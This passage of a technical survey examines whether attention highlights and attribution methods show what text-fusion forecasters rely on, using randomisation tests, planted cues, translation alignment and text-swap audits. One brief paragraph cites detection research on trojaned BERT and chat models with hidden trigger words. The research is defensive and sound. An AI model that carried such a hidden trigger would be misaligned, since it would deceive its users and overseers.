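They designed tasks where the correct map would differ from the map for a random network. In one, the network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. Another paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the correct object in the paired images. It had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests partly because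 of the images used in those tests.

The highlighted producer-price release has the same ambiguity. A good forecaster should probably use the percentages there, but an untrained scorer might mark them too. If randomisation left the highlights unchanged, training might have taught the scorer nothing, or the percentages might be the right tokens to highlight.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on the model as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied four explanation methods to three networks that locate objects in photographs, and scored how visibly each explanation changed when the network's parameters were randomised. All four methods scored 7 on one network and 5 on another, while on the third they scored either 1 or 5. The scores rest on visual judgements of 15 detections, but they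 suggest that a method that passes on one forecasting model may not pass on another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems with the parameter test. First, pure noise does very well on it because two noisy maps have nothing in common, so passing is at most a necessary condition for a map to be faithful. Second, randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to some part of an image, a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after randomisation. Guided backpropagation did worse than gradients on the parameter test but much better when they checked the maps by obscuring parts of the image. They advise against using the parameter test to rank methods.

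The result of a randomisation test can also depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. The maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Overlap among the top-scoring words is the more relevant measure for token highlights, because they usually show only those words.

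Researchers still use the tests, but with more modest aims. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the parameter test as a complementary diagnostic. Sarpong and Commey ask that any report of an attribution method include at least one randomisation test and separate measures of faithfulness and stability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a finding with results from many randomised networks, and describes even this as a low bar.

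### The tests applied to a forecaster

In a forecaster with attention over text, the equal-weights test means fixing the weight of each of the $m$ tokens at $1/m$, retraining, and comparing MSE on later announcements with that of the original model. If the error rises by more than it normally varies between seeds, weighting some tokens more than others helps the forecast, and the highlight is worth testing further. If it doesn't, accuracy gives no reason to trust the highlight. The text as a whole could still matter, because the equal average of the token vectors changes with the announcement. Only a text-swap test would settle whether it does.

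AURORA's attention weights are already close to equal. Sridhar and colleagues measured how evenly the model distributes attention over its ten condensed text vectors, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, and found an average of 0.975. A weight of about 0.21 on one vector and 0.087 on each of the others would give that figure. Any highlight derived from such weights would magnify small differences.

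For the seed test, a researcher would train several equally accurate copies with different random seeds and count how many highlighted tokens they share. GS-Fuse selects 256 anchor tokens, so two random selections from a 640-token script would share about 102 of them, or 40 percent, by chance. Little overlap beyond this would mean that the highlights mostly reflect the individual training run. High overlap would be harder to interpret, because every copy of GS-Fuse contains the same frozen language model, which could produce similar highlights without market data.

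GS-Fuse also shows how easily a highlight can pass one parameter test and fail another. Suppose the displayed tokens are those with the highest salience scores. Replacing the scorer's learned vector $w$ with random numbers would almost certainly change the ranking, so the highlights would pass. But in the equations that Zhang and colleagues print, those scores don't feed into the forecast. Randomising the gate and the decoder instead would ruin the forecasts but leave every highlight unchanged, so the highlights would fail. A tester therefore has to randomise the parameters that produce the forecast as well as those that produce the highlight.

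Random scorers are more useful as a comparison group. An economist could list the important phrases in a set of scripts before seeing any highlights. A researcher could then count how many of those phrases the trained scorer marks and how many each of 20 random scorers marks. The probability of the trained scorer beating all 20 by chance would be 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent, so that result would be evidence that training contributed to the sensible-looking pattern. Finding out whether the forecast depends on those phrases would still require a deletion test.

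To apply the label test to a forecasting model, a researcher would keep each announcement with its own past prices but pair it with the market reaction to a different announcement, then train the model on these false outcomes. Training must continue until the model has largely memorised them. Otherwise, the highlights may change only because the model has learned less. GS-Fuse makes two passes through the data in each training stage, which might not be enough.

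If "federal funds rate target range" remained highlighted after training on shuffled outcomes, the highlight could not be evidence that the model had learned how markets respond to the phrase. GS-Fuse might well fail this test, because its matching loss uses only prices from before the announcement, and shuffling the outcomes doesn't change those. Its highlights could still change indirectly, through layers that the forecasting loss also trains.

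A second version keeps past prices and outcomes together and shuffles only the texts. Sridhar and colleagues retrained TATS and MM-TSFLIB on shuffled texts, and the average error changed by no more than 0.01 percent. Highlights from either model might change after the shuffle and so pass the test, but they could hardly explain the model's accuracy, which doesn't depend on having the right text.

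## Cases with a known answer: planted cues and word alignment in translation

Retraining and randomisation can show that a highlight is uninformative, but they can't confirm that it marks the right words, because nobody knows which words a model relies on in an ordinary announcement. Researchers often compare methods with one another instead, but the methods may share an error even when attention, gradients and deletion all pick out "elevated".

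*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores 116 internal features of a language model and then changes those features to measure their real effects. In one version of the test, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method gave the same results. Their scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects, but the correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. Agreement among the three methods would therefore not have been evidence that they had the direction right.

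Researchers can create a known answer by planting a cue, which means adding words to the training texts and making the correct output depend on them. Translation offers another kind of known answer, because people who read both languages can mark which words correspond. But a model may translate well without relying on the correspondences they mark.

### Planted cues in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full IMDb reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20 percent with copies of existing texts. Into each copy they inserted special tokens at random positions, and they let those tokens alone determine the label. They used three kinds of cue:

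- Single token: one token indicates each label.
- Token in context: the same tokens count only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: two tokens both appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They then checked that the models used the cue. On test texts that all contained it, models trained on the enlarged data were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50 percent of the time, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Training on the enlarged data lowered average accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points.

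The table shows how well four attribution methods found the cue in IMDb reviews. Each figure is the average share of the cue's tokens that the method ranked first, for single-token cues, or in the top two, for the other cues.

| Method | Recurrent model: single | Recurrent: in context | Recurrent: ordered pair | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
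| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All four methods found the single token in the recurrent model, so that test gives no reason to prefer one. Their results differed on the other cues. Gradient length was the best method for BERT on both two-token cues, but it found only about half of the tokens in the recurrent model. It also has no sign, so it can't support the claim about direction.

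Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For the single token in BERT, integrated gradients scored 0.99 with mask symbols as the neutral baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding symbols. Averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its length reduced the score from 0.99 to about 0.4. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

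### Attention on a planted cue

Bastings and colleagues did not include attention. Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested it in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), using a recurrent classifier similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A classifier that ignored the articles would be right about half the time, but the trained classifier was right more than 97 percent of the time.

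Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention. Across 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3 percent. About nine-tenths of the attention therefore went to words that contained no information about the label.

In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The articles in the other half were decoys, all set to "a" or all to "the" at random. When the informative half came first, its articles received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, about four times their share of the words, but this varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 25.7 points). When the informative half came second, its articles received 12.0 percent and the decoys 12.6 percent.

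As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, much of this may happen because the recurrent encoder mixes information across tokens, but a token highlight would still mark the wrong words.

Rationale models did better on the first experiment. In these models, one network selects some of the words and a second classifies the text using only those words. Nearly all of them selected articles almost perfectly, but when decoys were present, they often selected those too.

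Attention can be much more informative in individual heads. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Although the names were in 0.3 percent of the training reviews, inserting the misleading name into a test review reduced accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. When the names were in 1 percent of reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name.

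Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few late attention heads by replacing parts of the computation. The most important head attended more to a planted name than to a random one. Switching off these heads reduced the accuracy loss from 30 points to 6. Their attribution method multiplies each token's attention weight in the important heads by the amount its value vector adds to the margin between the two labels. This product is the direct contribution $a_j\eta_j$ from the algebra of attention. The method distinguished planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did, and about as well as LIME or better, with one pass through the model instead of 3,000. It can mislead when the model stores the meaning of a whole sentence at its final period, because it then credits the period.

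Security research on planted trigger words gives mixed evidence on whether highlights show what a model relies on. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) found heads whose attention moved to the trigger, and an attribution score moved with it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) examines a chat model in which attention was high on the trigger, but also on punctuation and the fixed tokens of the chat format, so anyone who didn't already know the trigger would have had several candidates.

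### Cues that the model ignores

A method that finds a planted cue may be marking anything conspicuous, whether or not the model uses it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested for this with photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, a watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs. In another, it appeared on half of each. A third set had no watermarks.

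The model trained on the first set used the watermark. Its AUROC, an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished the animals. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three models, including the one trained on images without it. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, and whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for at most 3 percent.

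Text has no direct equivalent of a sharp edge, so the problem may be less severe for words. But Bastings and colleagues planted tokens that were new to the vocabulary, and some methods might have highlighted such tokens even in a model that ignored them. Eshuijs and colleagues' comparison with random names is a useful safeguard against this.

### Attention as word alignment

Researchers working on translation were the first to display attention as an explanation. Word alignment is the task of identifying which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) traces the task from older statistical systems to current ones. Word alignment inspired the attention mechanism, and early attention maps often paired words with their translations.

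In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared attention in six translation systems with word alignments from an automatic tool. In five systems, the most attended word was the aligned word 72.5 to 78.0 percent of the time. In the sixth, which translated German into English, the figure was 14.9 percent. In one example from this system, nearly all the attention was one position away from the expected word, yet the system also translated well. Koehn and Knowles had no intuitive explanation for the shift. The system's recurrent encoder mixes information across word positions, which would at least have made the shift workable.

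*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared attention with human word alignments of 508 German–English sentence pairs. Alignment error, which is zero for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for a simple attention system and 0.37 for one whose attention also took account of its previous step. GIZA++, a long-established statistical aligner, scored 0.31. Of the two attention systems, the one with the lower error also translated better, which suggests that alignment matters.

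The pattern was different within a sentence. Overall, 54 percent of the attention was on aligned words, with 68 percent for nouns and 49 percent for verbs. Attention for verbs departed from the human alignments almost twice as much as attention for nouns, but the system predicted verbs more accurately. Much of the remaining attention for verbs was on adverbs, auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects, which help determine the right verb form. Attention that counts as an alignment error can therefore help the translation.

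### When a poor alignment describes the model well

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found a more systematic reason for misalignment. They trained a Transformer on 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs and compared its cross-attention with human alignments. In at least 60.6 percent of the best layer's errors, the model attended to the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker instead of the corresponding German word.

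Those final tokens appear to contain little about the sentence. The length of their value vectors makes them useful. In every head that Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined, the end-of-sentence marker had a value vector of almost zero length. When they repeated the training with five seeds, the value vector of one final token shrank in this way in every model, though in one model it was the punctuation mark's rather than the end-of-sentence marker's.

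If token $e$ has a value vector close to zero, the output of an attention head is

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j \approx (1-a_e)\sum_{j\neq e}\frac{a_j}{1-a_e}\,v_j$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form for language models. The sum on the right is what the head would output if the other tokens shared all the attention, and $1-a_e$ scales it down. With a weight of 0.9 on the end marker, only a tenth of that output remains. The translation model then adds the result to a vector that represents the English words produced so far. High attention to the end marker therefore makes the model rely less on the German sentence and more on the English it has already produced.

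To check this reading, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added small random changes to the German input or to the preceding English words and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In a sentence that begins by addressing "ladies and gentlemen", the word "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English before it, as expected after "ladies and". Attention to the final tokens was also high for this word. The first piece of the surname "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the German.

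The results by word class across the whole test set fit the same explanation. More than half of the attention was on the final tokens for 49.1 percent of prepositions and similar words, which depend strongly on context, compared with 6.8 percent of numbers, which the model must take from the source. This is good evidence, although the direct comparison between attention and source contribution comes mainly from one example sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also did not force the model to attend elsewhere and measure the change in its translations.

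Their work shows that a poor alignment can still be useful, because the weight on the end marker indicates how much the model uses the source sentence at that step, even though it doesn't identify a corresponding word. When they set the weights on the final tokens to zero before reading off the alignments, the error fell from 47.7 to 39.3 percent, but the alignments no longer showed how little the model was using the source.

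BERT's separator token is another example of what researchers now call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists studies that found such tokens in newer models, including Llama and OLMo. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reproduces the behaviour with an artificial task in which a head must output nothing for flagged tokens. The trained model learned to give one token a near-zero value and to direct attention to it only for flagged inputs.

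A forecaster that adds the output of cross-attention to a price vector could use the same mechanism. Suppose its weights are 0.90 on a sentence's final period, 0.06 on "inflation" and 0.04 on "elevated", and the period's value vector is almost zero. The text then influences the combined vector about a tenth as much as it would if the two words shared all the attention. If the display leaves out punctuation and rescales the other weights, it shows 0.60 and 0.40, and the model appears to rely strongly on the announcement.

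Conversely, a sensible alignment does not show that the model relies on the aligned words, and this matters more for published highlights. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) trained a model's attention to follow words that people had marked as reasons. On one dataset, readers judged the resulting attention sensible 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent without this training. But searching in order of attention took an average of 17 words to reach the word with the most influence on the output, which was worse than searching at random. In GS-Fuse, a token can likewise match earlier prices closely without affecting the forecast.

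### The case for attribution methods, and the reply

Bastings and Filippova think researchers should stop trying to defend attention as a way to find which input words mattered to a prediction. Most papers in the dispute address that question, usually on behalf of a model's developer, and attribution methods are designed to answer it. Researchers even judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, in which case they could use the gradients directly. Computing gradients takes about one line of code and one backward pass through the model, so attention is little more convenient. Bastings and Filippova also cite work by Ding and colleagues on translation, the task that first showcased attention, in which attribution methods produced better word alignments.

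They do see other uses for attention. They think it is worthwhile to study what individual heads do, and that attention trained on human markings can help people complete a task faster. They also concede that a list of scores for separate words is an explanation only in a narrow sense, because it leaves out how the words interact.

The reply is that the advice to use an attribution method does not settle which one to use. In a film-review sentence shown by Bastings and colleagues, gradient length gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares six methods on two BERT-type classifiers and finds that the methods systematically favour certain words or positions. In Zhou and colleagues' image tests, the best of five methods placed an average of only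 69 percent of its scores on the altered region, although nearly all of the model's accuracy came from that region.

Some disagreement is to be expected, since, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods such as plain gradients and SHAP measure different quantities.

Bastings and Filippova have the stronger case about which tool to use, because attribution methods are at least designed to measure the right quantity. But the planted-cue results show that how well a method works on one model is a poor guide to how well it will work on another. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", which means training a model that must use a known feature and then checking whether the chosen method finds it.

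### Planting a cue in announcement data

For a forecaster, the cue has to change a number instead of a label. A researcher could insert one of two meaningless sentences into a random half of the announcements, "This release uses the cedar format" or "This release uses the maple format". A coin flip decides which, and the sentence goes at a random position. If $y$ is the real outcome, such as the change in a Treasury yield, the new training target is

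$$y' = y + \delta c$$

where $c$ is +1 for "cedar" and −1 for "maple", and $\delta$ is a size that the researcher chooses. The past prices stay the same. Because the coin flip is unrelated to anything else in the data, any forecast $\hat{y}$ that ignores the cue has an expected error on the marked announcements of

$$E[(y'-\hat{y})^2] = E[(y-\hat{y})^2] + \delta^2$$

With $\delta$ = 0.05 percentage points, ignoring the cue adds 0.0025 to the MSE. A more direct check is to replace "cedar" with "maple" in announcements kept out of training. If the forecaster has learned the cue fully, its forecast falls by $2\delta$, or 0.10 points. If a second forecaster is trained on the same texts with the real outcomes, its forecast should barely change.

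Economic datasets are small, so the planted effect must be large enough to detect. With 400 marked announcements and a $\delta$ of a quarter of the outcome's standard deviation, the average gap between the "cedar" and "maple" groups would be about five times its standard error. If the forecast still doesn't change with the planted word, the test can't assess the highlights, but it does raise doubts about whether the model can learn from text at all.

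Clark and colleagues' result means the test needs a decoy. The researcher could add sentences about a "granite" or "marble" series, equally often and also at random, that have no effect on the outcome. Useful highlights would mark "cedar" and "maple" far more often than "granite" and "marble". The comparison should use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average over each sentence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which plants invented facts to test methods for tracing a model's knowledge to its training documents, found that averaging hid the few tokens that mattered.

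A random half of the announcements have no cue, so that the model is trained on text with either cue and with none. Exchanging or deleting a cue therefore doesn't produce an unfamiliar kind of text. This matters because *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that training has prepared the model for.

A different decoy would distinguish alignment from reliance. Suppose "granite" appears when yields rose before the release and "marble" when they fell, again without changing the outcome. These words would be easy to match with past prices, so GS-Fuse's matching loss might well give them high salience. If swapping them left the forecast unchanged but both stayed highlighted, the highlights would reflect a match that the model did not use in its forecast.

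The researcher should repeat the test over several seeds, because attention varied so much between Zhou and colleagues' runs. The next step is a harder cue, such as one where "cedar" raises the outcome only in announcements that also contain the word "revised". Many of the methods that found a single token perfectly in IMDb reviews missed part of a cue like this, and a central bank statement is more likely to depend on combinations of words.

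## Audits that replace or mask the text given to forecasters

Planting a cue means retraining a forecaster on altered data. Researchers can also replace or mask ordinary text and measure how the forecasts change. Sridhar and colleagues did this with TATS, MM-TSFLIB and AURORA, the three forecasters whose fusion designs they describe.

### Five substitutes for the text

They used Time-MMD, a public benchmark that pairs numeric series with reports and web-search results in nine domains, including economy, health and security. They kept every numeric input the same and replaced the text with one of five substitutes:

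- Empty: no text at all.
- Constant: the sentence "Time series data point." for every date.
- Shuffled: real text from another date in the same domain.
- Cross-domain: real text from another domain with a similar date, such as health text for the economic series.
- Oracle: a sentence listing the true future values.

Each model ran at four forecast horizons with three seeds. TATS and MM-TSFLIB can each use different time-series networks, so Sridhar and colleagues tested eight networks in both. The table gives the change in mean MSE relative to runs with the original text.

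| Text given to the model | AURORA | MM-TSFLIB | TATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| Constant | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| Shuffled | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| Cross-domain | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| Oracle | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Text branch switched off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.54% |

No substitute text changed mean MSE by as much as 0.5 percent, and even supplying the correct answers made almost no difference. But switching off the text branch made MM-TSFLIB and TATS clearly worse.

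A forecaster uses its text branch if disabling the branch changes the forecast, and it uses the text's content if different texts lead to different forecasts. Developers usually test only whether the model uses the branch, and GS-Fuse's gate is based on the same kind of comparison, but a highlight on "inflation" makes sense only if the model uses the content.

Sridhar and colleagues ran AURORA as a pretrained model and changed only its input, but they retrained TATS and MM-TSFLIB on each substitute text. The retraining results show that the original text didn't make those two models more accurate. The forecasts of a copy trained on the original text could still depend on that text, just as a classifier can rely on attention weights that its task doesn't require.

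### A numeric column inside the text branch

The gain from the text branch has a simple explanation. Time-MMD also supplies a column of numbers, $p$, which a language model produced by forecasting each value from the earlier ones. It resembles a smoothed running average of the series. The released code for both models blends this column into the output:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{TATS}} = (1-w)\,f([x, \psi(E)]) + w\,p$$

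$$\hat{y}_{\text{MM-TSFLIB}} = (1-w)\,f(x) + w\,\bigl(\text{LN}(\phi(T)) + p\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the numeric history, $f$ is the time-series network, and $\psi(E)$ and $\phi(T)$ are the text vectors. LN (layer normalisation) puts a vector on a standard scale. The blend weight $w$ is 0.5 in TATS and 0.1 in MM-TSFLIB.

Every TATS forecast is therefore the average of the network's forecast and $p$. If the network forecasts a yield of 4.20 percent and $p$ is 4.00, TATS outputs 4.10. The standard way to switch off the text branch also sets $w$ to zero, so the output returns to 4.20. If accuracy falls, the drop is attributed to removing the text, although the model has also lost $p$, a second numeric forecast.

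To separate the two, Sridhar and colleagues varied the text and the column independently. The figures are again changes in mean MSE.

| Text | MM-TSFLIB, column intact | MM-TSFLIB, column set to zero | TATS, column intact | TATS, column set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00% | +1.52% | 0.00% | +20.16% |
| Empty | +0.05% | +1.62% | 0.00% | +20.17% |
| Constant | +0.16% | +1.63% | 0.00% | +20.16% |

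In MM-TSFLIB, removing the column while keeping the text worsens forecasts by 1.52 percent, which is most of the 1.87 percent gain that developers would attribute to the text branch. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (1.21 to 1.85 and 1.50 to 2.30). Replacing the text makes little difference with or without the column, so the column is the best explanation for the gain.

The evidence for TATS is less direct. Setting $p$ to zero removes half of each forecast, which inflates the error, so the 20 percent figure overstates the column's contribution. Sridhar and colleagues prefer the 7.54 percent figure from switching off the branch, which they attribute to the column because changing the text has no effect.

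The column may also contain information that a real forecaster would not have. The equations use its values for dates in the forecast period, and each value is defined to draw on the history before its date, so the value for the fifth step draws on outcomes from the first four. If the data files match these definitions, leaked outcomes may account for part of the gain.

TATS's code also blocked training of the layer that adapts the text vectors, leaving it at its random starting values. Sridhar and colleagues fixed this before running their tests. Even so, for most of the eight networks, the error in every domain was the same to two decimal places of a percent whichever text they trained on. Retraining on different inputs normally causes at least small differences, as it did with MM-TSFLIB, so the text columns may hardly affect the output in this code. DLinear, one of the eight networks,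 normally forecasts each column separately, which would prevent text columns from affecting the target. The TATS result may therefore reflect this implementation more than early fusion in general.

TATS's published equations also leave out the blend with $p$, which appears only in the code. GS-Fuse's published equations could be incomplete in the same way.

### Nearly equal attention in AURORA

AURORA doesn't use the numeric column, so Sridhar and colleagues examined its text branch directly. They took three measurements at the ten condensed vectors that carry the text into the time-series network.

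The gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors was not zero, so they do feed into the forecast. But attention over them was almost even for the original text and every substitute. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, it scored 0.975 or 0.976 whether the text was original, empty, unrelated or a list of the true future values. The squared difference between forecasts with and without text averaged at most 0.058, compared with a mean MSE of about 8.6.

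Even when attention weights are nearly equal, one vector has the highest weight. A designer could trace that vector back to the words that contributed most to it and highlight them. If a crop report replaced a central bank statement, the same procedure would highlight words in the crop report. Both sets of highlights could look sensible even if the swap barely changed the forecast.

Switching off AURORA's text branch did not change its error at all in any of the nine domains, yet replacing the text with an empty string changed the error on the economic series by 3.47 percent. Switching off the whole branch is the larger change, so its lack of effect is odd and needs checking. The switch may not have worked in those runs. The five text substitutes don't depend on the switch, so they remain the better evidence.

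### What the average error conceals

The headline percentages come from MSE averaged over nine domains with very different scales. AURORA's MSE is 72.7 on the security series and 0.033 on the economic series. Security accounts for about 94 percent of the average, and doubling the economic error would raise the average by only 0.04 percent. The headline result therefore provides almost no evidence about economic forecasts.

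The results for the economic series alone are less consistent. AURORA's error fell by 3.5 percent with empty text, but rose by 4.7 percent with the constant sentence, 2.2 percent with shuffled text and 4.1 percent with the true future values. In MM-TSFLIB, health text lowered the error on these series by 12.8 percent with one network, and empty text raised it by 10.8 percent with another.

Sridhar and colleagues attribute these changes to random variation on a very small base. The mixed signs support this explanation, because wrong text should usually make forecasts worse if the right text was helping. The audit makes a large benefit from economic text unlikely, but variation of this size could hide a real benefit of a few percent, which is about the gain that GS-Fuse's designers report from adding the event vector.

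MSE can also stay the same when individual forecasts change. Let $e$ be the original error, the outcome minus the forecast, and let $d$ be the change in the forecast after a text swap. The new squared error is $(e-d)^2$, so

$$\Delta\text{MSE} = E[d^2] - 2E[e\,d]$$

Exchanging texts can change a model's forecasts without changing their mean squared error (MSE) if some forecasts move towards the outcome while others move away. Suppose yields don't change after either of two announcements, and a model forecasts a rise of 0.10 percentage points after the first and no change after the second. If exchanging the texts exchanges the forecasts, each forecast moves by 0.10 points, but the MSE is 0.005 both before and after the exchange.

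A model would behave like this if it responded to the text without having learned anything useful from it. Its highlights might correctly mark the words that moved each forecast, yet an auditor who looked only at MSE would conclude that the text made no difference. An unchanged MSE shows that the right text doesn't improve accuracy, but showing that the model ignores the text requires $d$ to be close to zero.

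Even without cancelling, small changes in the forecasts are hard to detect from MSE. If $d$ is unrelated to the original error, forecasts can move by about 7 percent of their typical error while MSE rises by only 0.5 percent, since $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$.

The squared difference that Sridhar and colleagues measured for AURORA estimates $E[d^2]$. It averaged 0.041 for the original text, which is far smaller than an MSE of 8.6 but larger than the MSE on the economic series. It is unclear how far the economic forecasts moved, because they don't break the difference down by domain and part of it is noise. AURORA generates its forecasts by random sampling, and each forecast in this comparison averages only ten samples.

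### Limits of the benchmark and the encoders

All three models use frozen text encoders, which may discard much of what distinguishes one text from another. Sridhar and colleagues compared the vectors for consecutive texts in each domain and found an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with GPT-2 and 0.969 with BERT. The fusion module therefore receives almost the same vector every time, though it could in principle amplify the small differences. Training the encoder along with the forecaster might preserve more of the content.

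The oracle text is also a limited test, because language models split numbers into pieces that don't represent their size well. A model could respond to ordinary words and still fail to use a list of future values. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "a sharp rise is expected" would be a better test. The four substitutes without numbers avoid this problem, and they also had little effect on mean MSE.

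The remaining limitation is the benchmark, Time-MMD. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Fidel-TS*, criticise it because many of its series have only a few hundred observations and because its creators collected the texts afterwards by web search. Such a search may return documents that were written after the forecast date or that state the outcome. Any such leaks should have made the original text unusually helpful, yet the three forecasters gained nothing from it.

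### Weather forecasts that do help

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark with far more data and with text that would have been available when the forecast was made. Most of the text is scheduled weather forecasts for the period being predicted. They tested a forecasting model called FIATS with the correct text, with text from random other times and with no text. The last column of the table gives the lowest error among eight models that use only numbers.

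| Series and horizon | Correct text | Random text | No text | Best numeric model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary solar power, one day | 0.109 | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Calgary solar power, one week | 0.159 | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.186 |
| German renewable energy, one day | 0.044 | 0.112 | 0.128 | 0.084 |
| German renewable energy, one week | 0.065 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.130 |
| Jena atmospheric data, one day | 0.333 | 0.431 | 0.478 | 0.356 |
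| Jena atmospheric data, one week | 0.451 | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.540 |

Random text raised the MSE by 24 to 155 percent, making the forecasts about as accurate as those made with no text. This is strong evidence that FIATS uses the text's content, because the random texts came from the same source and differed only in describing the wrong time. In one example, the weather text described overcast skies and heavy rain in late April. FIATS forecast the resulting drop in solar power, while a model without text kept predicting normal output.

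Comparing FIATS with and without text exaggerates the benefit of the text, because a model built to use weather text may do badly without it. For a week of Calgary solar power, the correct text appears to cut the error by 40 percent, from 0.264 to 0.159. But the best numeric model has an error of 0.186, so the improvement over that model is 15 percent. Across the six rows, FIATS with the correct text still beats the best numeric model by a substantial margin, from 6 to 50 percent.

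Several differences could explain why text helped here and not in Sridhar and colleagues' audit. The series are much longer, with 2.8 million points in the German data alone. The texts also describe the period that the model has to forecast, and for the Jena weather series, the text is close to a forecast of the target itself. A frozen encoder is a less convincing explanation, because Xu and colleagues' software by default converts the text into vectors with a ready-made embedding model, and FIATS could evidently use content in that form.

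Xu and colleagues also tested GPT4MTS, whose text input comes only from the past. It did not beat the best numeric model in any of the 24 combinations of dataset and horizon. The two forecasters have different designs, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the text's timing, but it fits the idea that text helps when it adds information about the future.

An economic announcement falls between these cases. It comes out before the forecast period and may signal future policy, but it doesn't describe tomorrow's yields the way a weather forecast describes tomorrow's sunshine. Xu and colleagues left out economics because they could not guarantee the timing of news or exclude texts that give away the outcome. Their result shows that a text-fusion forecaster can use the content of its text, but it doesn't show that a forecaster trained on central bank statements does so.

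### Fourteen tasks with and without text

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, compared models with and without text on 14 datasets. Some of the text models fused separate encoders, as GS-Fuse does. Others were general language models prompted with both the numbers and the text.

A model without text had the lowest mean squared error (MSE) on 6 of the 14 datasets, a fused model on another 6, and a prompted language model on 2. Models without text had the lowest mean absolute error on 7. Adding text to the pretrained forecaster Chronos made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.416 for MSE).

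On the economic dataset, the effect of adding text depended heavily on the model. Text reduced the MSE of DLinear, a simple linear model, from 0.161 to 0.137, but raised that of Chronos from 0.061 to 0.153 and that of PatchTST from 0.014 to 0.019. PatchTST without text was the best model overall, so reporting only DLinear would have misled readers about what economic text adds.

Zhang, Han and colleagues conclude from all their comparisons that text helps most when the text model is strong, the time-series model is relatively weak, the fusion method suits the task, training data is plentiful, and the text contains information that past numbers lack. Stronger text models clearly did better among prompted language models, but in fused models the size of the text encoder was only slightly related to accuracy.

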